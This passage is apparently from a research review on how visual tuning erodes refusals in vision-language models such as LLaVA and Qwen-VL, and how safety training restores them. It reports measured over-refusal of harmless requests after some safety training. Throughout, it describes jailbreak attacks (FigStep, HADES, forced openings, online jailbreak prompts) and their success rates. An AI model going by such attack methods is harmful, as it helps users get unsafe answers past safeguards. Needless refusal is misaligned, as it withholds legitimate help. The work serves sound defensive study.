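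LLaVA-1.5-7B also scored 12 points below Vicuna on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Zong and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of text without images, so T − B measures the effect of the whole tuning recipe. Earlier research they cite found that even a little further training on text can weaken refusals.

### What cleaning the data and adding refusals restored

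Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over the training data to find harmful material. It flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples, a tiny share of the total. They then retrained the models without the flagged examples.

Cleaning reduced the erosion but didn't remove it. The 7-billion-parameter model's rise on unsafe XSTest questions fell from 17 points to 13, and the larger model's rise with the forced opening fell from 24.4 points to 13.7. Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples, so we can't conclude from the remaining erosion that harmless data is enough to cause it. Zong and colleagues also don't report repeat training runs, which would show how much two models trained on the same data differ. With Llama Guard as the judge, the cleaned 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the original on plain AdvBench requests (9.4% compared with 6.9%).

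Zong and colleagues also trained versions with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of adjustments. On harmful text, safety had eroded more in the LoRA versions than in the fully trained ones, but cleaning removed most of that difference. The researchers suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a handful of harmful examples.

They then built VLGuard, a dataset meant to teach vision-language models to refuse. Its training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, drawn from collections of photographs, memes and advertisements. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, wrote an instruction and a refusal for each harmful image. For each harmless image, it wrote one safe and one unsafe instruction and answered both. A separate test set has 1,000 images.

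Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone cut its acceptance of unsafe XSTest questions to zero, but its acceptance of safe ones fell to 41.6%. With 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples added to the training data, the model accepted 6.0% of unsafe questions and 80.8% of safe ones, both better than the original Vicuna's results. The refusals were therefore easy to bring back, which fits a shift in the model's threshold for refusing better than a lost ability to recognise harm.

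This repair worked on text even though every VLGuard example has an image. But Lee and colleagues found that most of the harmful answers to text-only requests persisted after similar training.

The reverse experiment says more about the two causes. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing set of text-only safety examples, again mixed with 5,000 LLaVA examples, and compared it with the version trained on VLGuard:

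| Safety training | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, forced opening | Unsafe instruction, safe image | Harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Text only | 0.0% | 8.9% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

After text-only training, the model refused harmful text far more reliably than Vicuna did, yet it still answered 87% of the FigStep requests. Backbone safety erosion can't be the main reason for those answers, because repairing the text refusals barely changed how often the model answered FigStep. The table doesn't isolate the image's effect in percentage points, though, because AdvBench, VLGuard and FigStep use different requests.

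### Three model pairs with jailbreak text

Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured only the total rise, V − B, because their tuned models always received either a blank image or a photograph. The photograph was the one in LLaVA's training data that best matched the question. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. They asked 40 questions covering eight prohibited scenarios, each plainly and with four jailbreak prompts.

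All three tuned models gave more harmful answers than their backbones, though the increase was smaller for the Qwen and InternLM pairs than for LLaVA. Human labelling is a strength of the study because a person can tell a harmful answer from one that merely fails to refuse. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and their agreement on 100 answers used to check consistency was 0.674 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so a difference of a few points may reflect labelling error.

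The two rises reported for LLaVA, 27.5 points with jailbreak prompts and 6 without, may have been swapped. With 40 plain questions and one type of image, the difference can only move in steps of 2.5 points, which allows 27.5 but not 6. With 160 jailbreak queries, both 27.5 and 6.25 are possible. However, averaging over the two image types would also allow 6.25 for the plain questions, and Pantazopoulos and colleagues discarded 38 unusable answers, which changes the totals slightly. LLaVA was less safe than Vicuna in both conditions, but it's unclear whether jailbreak prompts widened the gap.

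The matching photograph led to more harmful answers than the blank image on plain questions, but the reverse was true with jailbreak prompts. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that responding to the question and the image competes with the model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak prompt is a stronger signal than the content of the image.

The jailbreak prompts were already public, and the developers of these models don't fully disclose their training data, so a developer may have trained a backbone to refuse these particular prompts. If so, B would be unusually low, and the rise would overstate how much general safety the tuned model had lost.

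### Backbone, text only, blank image and harmful image

One early study filled all three cells with the same requests. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, which introduced the HADES attack, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) first tested six models without the attack. They used GPT-4 to write 750 harmful instructions across five topics, each built around one harmful keyword. They gave the same wording to the backbone, to the vision-language model without an image, to that model with a blank image, and to that model with a photograph of the keyword, then used Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human judgements of harm, to judge the responses.

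| Model | Backbone weights during visual tuning | Backbone (B) | Text only (T) | Blank image | Harmful photo | Erosion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | all trained | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% | −2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | LoRA | 28.9% | 26.7% | 51.7% | 62.8% | −2.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LoRA | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% | +8.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | frozen | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% | +2.7 |
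| Gemini Pro Vision | undisclosed | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% | −7.5 |
| GPT-4V | undisclosed | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% | +3.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 scores slightly below Vicuna on text alone, so it shows no erosion here and the whole rise comes from the image. A blank image adds 28 points and a harmful photograph adds 42. For MiniGPT-v2, erosion accounts for 8.5 points and the photograph for another 35.

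MiniGPT-4's backbone was frozen, so its text-only score should equal Llama 2's, but harmful answers rose from 1 to 21 out of 750. Something other than the language weights must have changed, perhaps the prompt template or the decoding settings. If such a change can add 2.7 percentage points, LLaVA's difference of −2.8 points can't be distinguished from zero.

The two closed models are even less informative. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as the backbones, but neither company had disclosed how its text model and its vision-language model were related. Gemini Pro Vision also scored exactly zero on text-only requests, which is odd because it answered 23% of the same requests when they came with a blank image. The service may have blocked or failed to process requests without an image.

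The result for LLaVA conflicts with Zong and colleagues' finding, although both groups compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Vicuna-1.5-7B. One difference is the requests they used. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid openly harmful words such as "illegal" when writing instructions, and Vicuna answered 28.9% of them, compared with 3.3% of those in AdvBench.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the conflict. With a baseline of 28.9%, plenty of requests are near the threshold for an answer, so a general shift towards complying should be easy to see. If the odds of an answer had risen by a factor of 3.4, as they did on unsafe XSTest questions, LLaVA would have answered about 58% of the instructions, but it answered 26%. The different judges may explain part of the difference. A model that refuses less often but gives vaguer answers would score as less safe with a word list and no worse with a judge of harmful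 content. Neither group tested this, though both found that MiniGPT-v2's safety eroded.

Li and colleagues conclude from the table that the more parameters visual tuning changes, the less safety remains. They base this on the tests with harmful photographs, where the fully trained LLaVA scored worse than the LoRA version. But on text alone, the two versions scored within a point of each other, and Zong and colleagues found more erosion with LoRA.

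The summary might still hold for requests with images. A blank image added 25 points to MiniGPT-v2 but only 6 to MiniGPT-4, which keeps the same Llama 2 backbone frozen. Training the backbone on images may make a model more likely to answer whenever an image is present, without much change in how often it refuses text-only requests. V − T counts such a change as an image effect even though training caused it. The two MiniGPT models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether training explains the gap.

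To check the judge, Beaver-dam, three people labelled LLaVA-1.5's answers, and their harmfulness rates came within about 3 points of Beaver-dam's on every topic. But those answers came only from the full HADES attack, where around 90% were harmful. The check therefore gives little evidence of how the judge handles the refusals and borderline answers that dominate the backbone and text-only conditions.

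### Newer pairs

Recent comparisons of backbones with their tuned models have mostly measured abilities other than refusal. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, took the language model out of each vision-language model and gave the same text to it and to a reference language model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, Qwen3-VL scored 5.4 points below Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-VL 9.6 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

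Their study includes the control that the LLaVA comparisons lack, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with further text-only training. It had the same IFEval score as the original, so further training by itself doesn't explain Qwen2.5-VL's loss. Qwen3-VL failed 56 prompts that Qwen3-8B passed and passed 27 that Qwen3-8B failed. The net change in score therefore understates how many results changed, and the same could be true of a refusal test.

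Choi and colleagues caution that the reference model may not be the multimodal model's direct ancestor. This matters even more for safety, since developers may add or remove refusals at any later stage. Choosing a base model that never learned to refuse would make B too high and could hide erosion entirely. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) also finds that, on identical text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B's. LLaVA likewise didn't reliably return to its backbone's behaviour when there was no image.

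Newer models have text-only scores on harmful requests but no matching backbone scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 472 direct harmful requests in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* With text alone, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7%. Since erosion can't be larger than T, it was at most 3.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 9.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these requests. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 2 of 100 text-only requests.

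Those bounds apply only to plain wording. When Zhang and colleagues put a different set of harmful requests into four encoded forms, Qwen3-VL-8B's text-only rate rose to between 17% and 63%. Visual tuning may have contributed to this increase, or Qwen3-8B may be just as vulnerable. Testing Qwen3-8B on the same encoded requests would help distinguish the two explanations, but none of these studies did so.

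## Retraining Llama-2 on filtered image data

Zong and colleagues still found safety erosion after they cleaned LLaVA's training data, but their filter may have missed some harmful examples. Lee and colleagues filtered both the text and the images, started from a backbone with stronger refusals and tested the model throughout training. They also tried several kinds of safety training, which affected text and image requests very differently.

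### Filtering, training and erosion

Lee and colleagues started from Llama-2-Chat 7B and followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. They first ran Llama Guard 3 over every question and answer and an image classifier over every picture, and dropped an example if either flagged it. The classifier detects "not safe for work" images, which usually means sexual ones, so it may have missed pictures of weapons or drugs. The text filter is more convincing because Llama Guard 3 was also the judge in the safety tests, so the filter had removed the answers that the judge counts as harmful and the model can't simply have copied them.

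They tested the model every 400 training steps, or about every 25,600 examples. The text-only requests came from SorryBench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, and WildJailbreak, whose requests imitate jailbreaks that people have used.

| Test | Llama-2-Chat | After visual tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, harmful answers | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| **Text-only average** | **10.4%** | **54.4%** |
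| XSTest, harmless questions answered | 32.0% | 80.4% |

Erosion on these requests is therefore 44 points, far more than Zong and colleagues found for LLaVA on plain requests. Much of the difference probably comes from how the requests are worded. The published averages imply that about 88% of the text requests came from WildJailbreak, where erosion was 47 points, compared with 20 on SorryBench.

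The rate of harmful answers rose as training went on. A change of prompt template would have raised the rate from the first test, so it can't explain the rise. General damage to the language model is also an unlikely cause, because the average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after tuning.

The results fit LLaVA's general shift towards complying with requests. The odds of a harmful answer rose about fivefold on SorryBench and elevenfold on WildJailbreak, and the odds of answering XSTest's harmless questions rose about ninefold.

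The backbone's starting point is less certain. Llama-2-Chat refused 68% of XSTest's harmless questions in Lee and colleagues' tests, but only about 32% in Zong and colleagues' tests. A stricter system prompt or a different way of counting refusals could explain the difference. If Lee and colleagues ran the backbone with a stricter prompt than the tuned model, B is too low and 44 points overstates the erosion.

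They also report a replication with Vicuna as the backbone, in which harmful answers to text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. However, the tuned model's four published scores are identical to those they give elsewhere for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B. These scores may therefore come from the public model, whose makers didn't apply this filter. The result supports the finding that tuning erodes safety, but it may not be a second test of filtered data.

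### Why the gap between 54.4% and 96.2% isn't an image effect

The tuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 96.2% of requests on three image benchmarks (MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and SIUO), compared with 54.4% of text-only requests. The 42-point difference can't be attributed to the images alone, because the text-only test used different questions.

Different questions can produce a gap this large. The same tuned model scored 26.2% on SorryBench and 58.1% on WildJailbreak, a difference of 32 points, though neither test used images. MM-SafetyBench also includes questions on law, finance and health that LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered even when they were asked in plain text.

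SIUO pairs an image and a text that are each harmless alone but unsafe together. Removing the image therefore removes the harm, so the remaining text can't serve as a text-only version of the same request.

There also can't be a backbone score to compare with the 96.2%. The closest substitute would be the model's score at the end of stage one, when the connector works but the backbone's weights haven't changed. If the model already answered nearly all the image requests at that point, changes to the backbone couldn't be the reason.

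### Text and image refusals respond to different training

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of restoring refusals. The first used VLGuard, a dataset in which every safety example has an image, either mixed into visual tuning or as further training afterwards. The second was preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the safer one. Llama-2-Chat had already had preference training, so they used Tulu-2 for this method, a model with the same architecture that had been trained only by imitation.

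| Backbone and safety training | Text only | With images | XSTest, harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat, VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Tulu-2, text-only preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Tulu-2, image preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |
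| Vicuna, none | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% |
| Vicuna, VLGuard mixed in | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% |
| Vicuna, text-only preferences | 47.7% | 89.9% | 29.5% |

Mixing VLGuard into Llama 2's visual tuning lowered the image score by 93 points but the text score by only 10. Text-only preference training lowered the text score more but left the image scores around 90%.

A single refusal threshold for text and image requests can't explain the results from the two safety-trained Vicuna models. With a single threshold, any training that made a model answer fewer harmful text requests would also make it answer fewer image requests. The model trained on text preferences answered slightly fewer harmful text requests than the one trained on VLGuard (47.7% compared with 51.1%), but far more image requests (89.9% compared with 8.0%). Both models were given the same text requests and the same image requests, so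 the mismatch between the benchmarks doesn't affect this argument.

This is the study's strongest evidence for two separate faults. The text-only half is less clear than it looks, though, because changes in percentages near 95% understate an improvement. Text-only preference training cut Tulu-2's odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 2.6 on text requests and 2.1 on image requests. For Vicuna, the factors were 1.6 on text and 4 on images. Some of the benefit of text-only training evidently carried over to image requests. Zong and colleagues' text-only safety training, which left FigStep at 87%, separated the two faults better.

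Training on images can also reduce harmful answers to text. Tulu-2's rate of harmful answers to text fell to 19.5% after training on image preferences (or about 23%, if the two text benchmarks have the same weights as in the other rows). VLGuard training after visual tuning cut both rates to 0.7%, but the resulting model refused nearly three-quarters of XSTest's harmless questions. Its score on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have been refusing or answering in a form the scorer couldn't parse.

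Mixing VLGuard into visual tuning didn't restore safety on text prompts for Lee and colleagues, although a similar mixture worked for Zong and colleagues. The share of refusals in the training data may explain the difference. VLGuard has about 2,000 refusals, which made up roughly a quarter of the data when Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary examples, but well under 1% of a full visual tuning run.

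*Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) provides the main counter-evidence. It tested unlearning, which makes known harmful answers less probable, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with text-only data. Harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard, fell from 16.2% to 6.0% on held-out text requests. The text-only training also worked against an attack that pairs optimised images with harmless-looking text, reducing harmful answers from 75.7% to 7.5%.

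Unlearning differs from ordinary refusal training because it targets the harmful answer itself. The backbone generates that answer whether the request is text or an image, so suppressing it could work even if the model still fails to recognise the harmful image. Backbone safety erosion and visual jailbreaks can therefore be separate faults and still share a remedy, but this result does rule out the stronger claim that text-only training can never protect against images.

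### Did the model only learn the format of the tests?

MM-SafetyBench and FigStep have distinctive layouts and stock instructions, so the drop from 96.2% to 3.1% may have happened because the model learned to refuse requests that look like them, without recognising any harm. If so, the low image score is weak evidence that retraining repaired the image fault.

Lee and colleagues' own results are mixed. With VLGuard mixed in, the tuned Llama 2 answered 0.4% of MM-SafetyBench and none of FigStep, but still gave harmful answers to 39.5% of SIUO, which has no such layout. That is well below the original 96.0%, so the training carried over to some extent. The model also wasn't refusing pictures in general, since its accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed (64.3% to 64.1%).

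The most direct test comes from Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*. They replaced VLGuard's images with unrelated harmless ones and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the result. Harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench fell from 96.4% to 0.2%, exactly as with the original images. In a further experiment, they took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images, replaced the answers with a stock refusal and added 5,000 ordinary examples. This data contained no harmful requests, yet the rate of harmful answers fell to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep.

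The refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe text questions rose only from 75.5% to 82.0%, compared with 96.5% after VLGuard training. Text and image refusals again responded differently to retraining. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could recognise harmful image requests all along, but visual tuning had taught it to answer anything that came with an image.

But it could also have learned to refuse image requests unlike the ordinary LLaVA examples in the mixture. It answered 99.9% of harmless requests from the same source as those examples, but only 88.4% of those from another collection, MMInstruct. This difference suggests some sensitivity to format, though not enough to explain why it refused about 94% of MM-SafetyBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data.

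When they added about 13,000 harmless refusals to the full visual tuning of Vicuna, MM-SafetyBench fell only to 58.9% and FigStep stayed at 99.4%. Lee and colleagues' mixed run on the same backbone, which used VLGuard's roughly 2,000 refusals, averaged 8.0% across the image tests. The judges differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the content of the safety examples matters and that the model learned more than a habit of refusing images.

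Other experiments show how uneven such training can be:

- Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, trained the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT on VLGuard. Harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 14.8% on MM-SafetyBench, but only from 84.8% to 62.6% on FigStep.
- Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse FigStep requests. Its rate on the optimised-image attack fell only from 75.7% to 61.1%, and on another image benchmark it didn't fall at all.
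- Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that a VLGuard-trained LLaVA relied partly on superficial wording. Unsafe requests succeeded 29% of the time, up from near zero, when they opened with a word that the training data linked to normal answers. Paraphrases without that word had little effect. Opening harmless requests with a word linked to refusals made the model refuse some of them.
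- *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 95%.

The rival reading is therefore partly right, and a score near zero on MM-SafetyBench or FigStep shouldn't count as proof that a model recognises harmful images. Testing harmless requests in the same layouts would settle much of the question. If a safety-trained model refused a FigStep-style picture asking for a list of pasta dishes, it would have learned to refuse the layout. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report this control.

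### Freezing layers 6 to 14

Lee and colleagues also investigated where in the backbone the erosion happens. Llama-2-Chat 7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. An earlier study of text-only models, *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising harmful requests.

They gave harmful questions to the original and the tuned model and compared the list of numbers each layer produced at the last position. Their measure was cosine similarity:

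cosine similarity = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h comes from the original model and h′ from the tuned one, and a value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest. We can infer little about safety from this decline alone. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so differences tend to build up with depth whatever the model has learned.

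The better test was to repeat visual tuning with some layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only freeze that helped. Freezing the 17 layers above them did not help, even though those layers had changed the most from the original, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training fewer weights. Changes in the middle layers seem to cause part of the erosion, but much of it remains with those layers frozen, since 41.3% is still about 31 points above the backbone's 10.4%.

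The unfrozen model in this table scores 58.6% on text, while the main experiment gives 54.4% for what should be the same model. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowers the text score by 17 points relative to the first figure, but by only 13 relative to the second. The mismatch also shows that a difference of a few points between rows may mean nothing.

Freezing reduced harmful answers more on text than on images (17.3 compared with 5.8 percentage points), and Lee and colleagues infer that the safety knowledge in these layers mostly concerns text. But the image score has the same ceiling problem as before, and the odds of a harmful answer fell by a factor of more than three on images, compared with a factor of two on text. The result therefore doesn't establish that the protected layers help only with text. Freezing was still no practical defence, because the model answered nine in ten image requests.

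Li and colleagues searched for individual safety neurons, and their results give some support to the text-centred explanation. They looked for neurons whose removal makes a model refuse less, removing each candidate by fixing it at its average value on safe requests. In ten newer models, they found 48 to 130 such neurons for text, concentrated in the middle layers, but at most nine for images. If Llama 2 is similar, freezing its middle layers would protect much of what it uses to refuse text requests.

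The text neurons also affected refusals of harmful images. Disabling them cut refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average, and by 20 points when the text was neutral and only the image was harmful. Visual tuning that damages these neurons could therefore weaken both kinds of refusal.

### Later models tested with and without images

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and a judge rated the worst of three answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. The model scored 41.2 on text questions and 70.7 on questions with images. A version with far fewer trainable weights scored 1.2 and 39.1, so a text-only test would have missed almost all of its misalignment.

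As in Lee and colleagues' study, the 150 text questions were different from the 250 image questions, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the effect of using images. The training data were also deliberately harmful, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary visual tuning.

Lou and colleagues made a better-matched comparison. They tested four models trained to reason at length before answering, along with the vision-language models they came from. All of them received the MM-SafetyBench requests once with the image and once with a written caption in its place:

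| Original model → reasoning model | Caption instead of image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → R1-Onevision | 48.2% → 65.0% | 66.5% → 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B → LLaVA-CoT | 58.5% → 60.1% | 38.5% → 72.3% |
| Kimi-VL → Kimi-VL-Thinking | 57.6% → 55.7% | 47.7% → 61.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B → MM-Eureka | 48.6% → 50.2% | 59.6% → 60.1% |

R1-Onevision became less safe by a similar amount with images and with captions. LLaVA-CoT became 34 points less safe with images but hardly changed with captions, and Kimi-VL-Thinking followed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Further training can therefore make a model less safe with images while barely changing how it responds to the same request in words.

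These comparisons start from models that already accept images, so they measure the effect of reasoning training and can't provide the missing backbone baseline. The captions, written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, may also convey the harm more or less clearly than the images do. Any such difference affects the gap between the two columns more than the change within each, because the original and reasoning models receive the same requests within each condition.

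## Taking the image away and seeing whether refusals return

When a vision-language model answers a harmful request that comes with an image, a tester can delete the image and send the same words again. If the model now refuses, it has kept its ability to refuse that request after tuning, and the image must have suppressed the refusal. Such results are the main evidence that the backbone's safety survives visual tuning.

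### The same request without its picture

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* reports this test for five models, using 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset. Each request comes with a harmless photograph but makes sense without it. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time when the photographs were included (Qwen-VL-Chat did better), but all five gave harmless answers to nearly every request once the photographs were removed.

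In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tried more versions of the input on three models built on Vicuna. Besides VLSafe, they used 330 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and added a photograph to each. The table shows the share of answers that their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rated unsafe.

| Model | Photo | Blank image | Noisy photo | Caption instead | No image |
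|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VLSafe** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| **Jailbreak prompts** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 23.9% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.4% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| ShareGPT4V | 19.3% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |

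Within each row, the weights and the written request stay the same, so erosion can't explain why the images made the models less safe.

### No image, a blank image and a caption

The last columns of the table look like three ways of taking the picture away, but each one removes something different.

| Condition | Visual tokens present? | Picture's content present? | What refusals indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
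| No image | no | no | the weights can still refuse these words |
| Blank image | yes | no | visual tokens alone don't stop the refusal |
| Caption | no | as far as the caption gives it | the model refuses the same meaning in words |

With both a blank image and no image, a tester can split the image effect in two:

image effect = (photo − blank image) + (blank image − no image)

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, adding the photograph raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 60 points. A blank image produced 55 of those points, and the photograph's content added the other 5. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the blank image led to more unsafe answers than the photograph did. Content matters more when the picture shows the harm. In the HADES experiment, content accounted for 14 of the 42 points that harmful photographs added to LLaVA-1.5's score.

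The no-image test works only if the text contains the whole request. Deleting the picture from a FigStep request, or from one of MM-SafetyBench's reworded questions, also removes the harmful content, so a harmless answer is not evidence about refusals. Replacing the picture with a caption avoids this problem, but the caption may leave out the harmful detail or state it more plainly than the picture did.

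Even a caption of a harmless photograph can change how often a model answers unsafely. On VLSafe, captions raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 1.9% to 5.5%. With the jailbreak prompts, captions lowered the rate from 12.7% to 4.9%, perhaps because the extra text interfered with the jailbreak wording.

### Turning the picture into text

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* presents ECSO, a defence that uses captions and needs no retraining. The model first answers the request as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it classifies the answer as harmful, it writes a caption of the picture that takes the request into account. It then answers again using the caption instead of the picture, with an instruction to respond in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way".

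ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers on VLSafe from 20.5% to 91.8%. In the eight plainly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, with combined images, the share rose from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper prints the first of these averages as 32.1%, which matches neither its own rows nor the 37.6-point gain it reports.)

Most of ECSO's gain on VLSafe doesn't depend on removing the picture. When the picture was left in beside the caption at the last step, the model still gave harmless answers to 85.6% of requests, which preserved 65 of the 71 points gained. Those 65 points must come from the caption, the safety instruction or the new layout of the prompt. The ECSO paper reports that the instruction helps but doesn't solve the problem by itself. Leaving the picture in reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

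The plain deletion test is therefore better evidence than the defence, because it adds no caption and no instruction.

The self-judging step has a similar weakness. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified 95% of 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe, and including the picture made little difference. This suggests the model still recognises harm after failing to refuse. However, the unsafe answers came from safety benchmarks and the safe ones from ordinary LLaVA training questions, so the model could have done well by recognising the topic.

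### Erosion that easy requests can hide

A score near zero without an image is evidence of little erosion only on the requests tested. VLSafe's requests are openly harmful, like the plain AdvBench requests that showed little of LLaVA's erosion. The same LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 18% of MM-SafetyBench's text-only questions in the eight harmful scenarios, and to more than half of those about malware. Lee and colleagues' tuned Llama 2 answered 54% of their harder text requests.

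Liu and colleagues say the safety they recover is that of the language backbone, but they measure their backbone score on the tuned model without the image (T, not B).

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* does include a comparison with the original language models. Its developers ran ECSO's last step once with the tuned language model and once with the untouched one:

| Model | VLSafe, tuned | VLSafe, untouched | MM-SafetyBench, tuned | MM-SafetyBench, untouched |
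|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.8% | 93.3% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 93.3% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 95.9% | 96.3% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| InternLM-XComposer | 81.6% | 89.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% |

These are shares of harmless answers, so higher is safer. The untouched model was safer in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by less than 2 points, but InternLM-XComposer lost 7.4 points on VLSafe. So a model can lose some safety even when most of its refusals return. The gaps would probably be larger without the safety instruction in the prompt.

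An incomplete return of refusals doesn't prove erosion either. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, applied ECSO's captioning to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the HADES requests. The rate of harmful answers fell from 74–85%, depending on the type of picture, to about 30%. In the original HADES experiment, Vicuna, LLaVA's backbone, answered 29% of these requests on its own. The two experiments used different judges, so the match may be partly luck. Still, captioning may have brought refusals back to about the backbone's original rate.

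Deleting the image also doesn't show what caused the image effect. Training itself may teach a model to answer whenever an image is present, as the HADES comparison of the two MiniGPT models suggested.

### How an image could stop a refusal

One explanation starts from the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer produces at the last position of the prompt. This state largely determines how the answer begins. The argument then goes as follows:

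1. The backbone learned to refuse from text, and so from the internal states that text produces.
2. Adding visual tokens moves the state at the last position, even if the picture is blank.
3. A harmful request with an image can land outside the region where the backbone learned to refuse, and the model answers it.
4. Moving the state back should therefore bring the refusal back.

For the second step, Liu and colleagues plotted the last-layer states in two dimensions. Inputs with an image (photo, blank or noise) clustered apart from inputs without one, with or without a caption. This is weak evidence by itself, and a much weaker test than the fourth step, because any model that can use pictures has to represent whether one is there.

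Their correction method, CMRM, compares three states: h_o for the request with its real image, h_c for the request with a meaningless image, and h_t for the request alone. It then computes

corrected state = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

The bracketed term is the shift from "some image" back to "no image". Adding it should undo the effect of having an image while keeping what the real picture contributes. The factor α sets the strength of the correction, with 1 being a full correction. One formula in the paper subtracts the term instead, presumably by mistake. CMRM applies the correction at the last position in every layer. One version calculates the term for each request, and another uses less compute by applying one shared direction to a whole dataset.

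On VLSafe, the per-request version cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the shared direction cut them to 5.4%. Several controls support the explanation:

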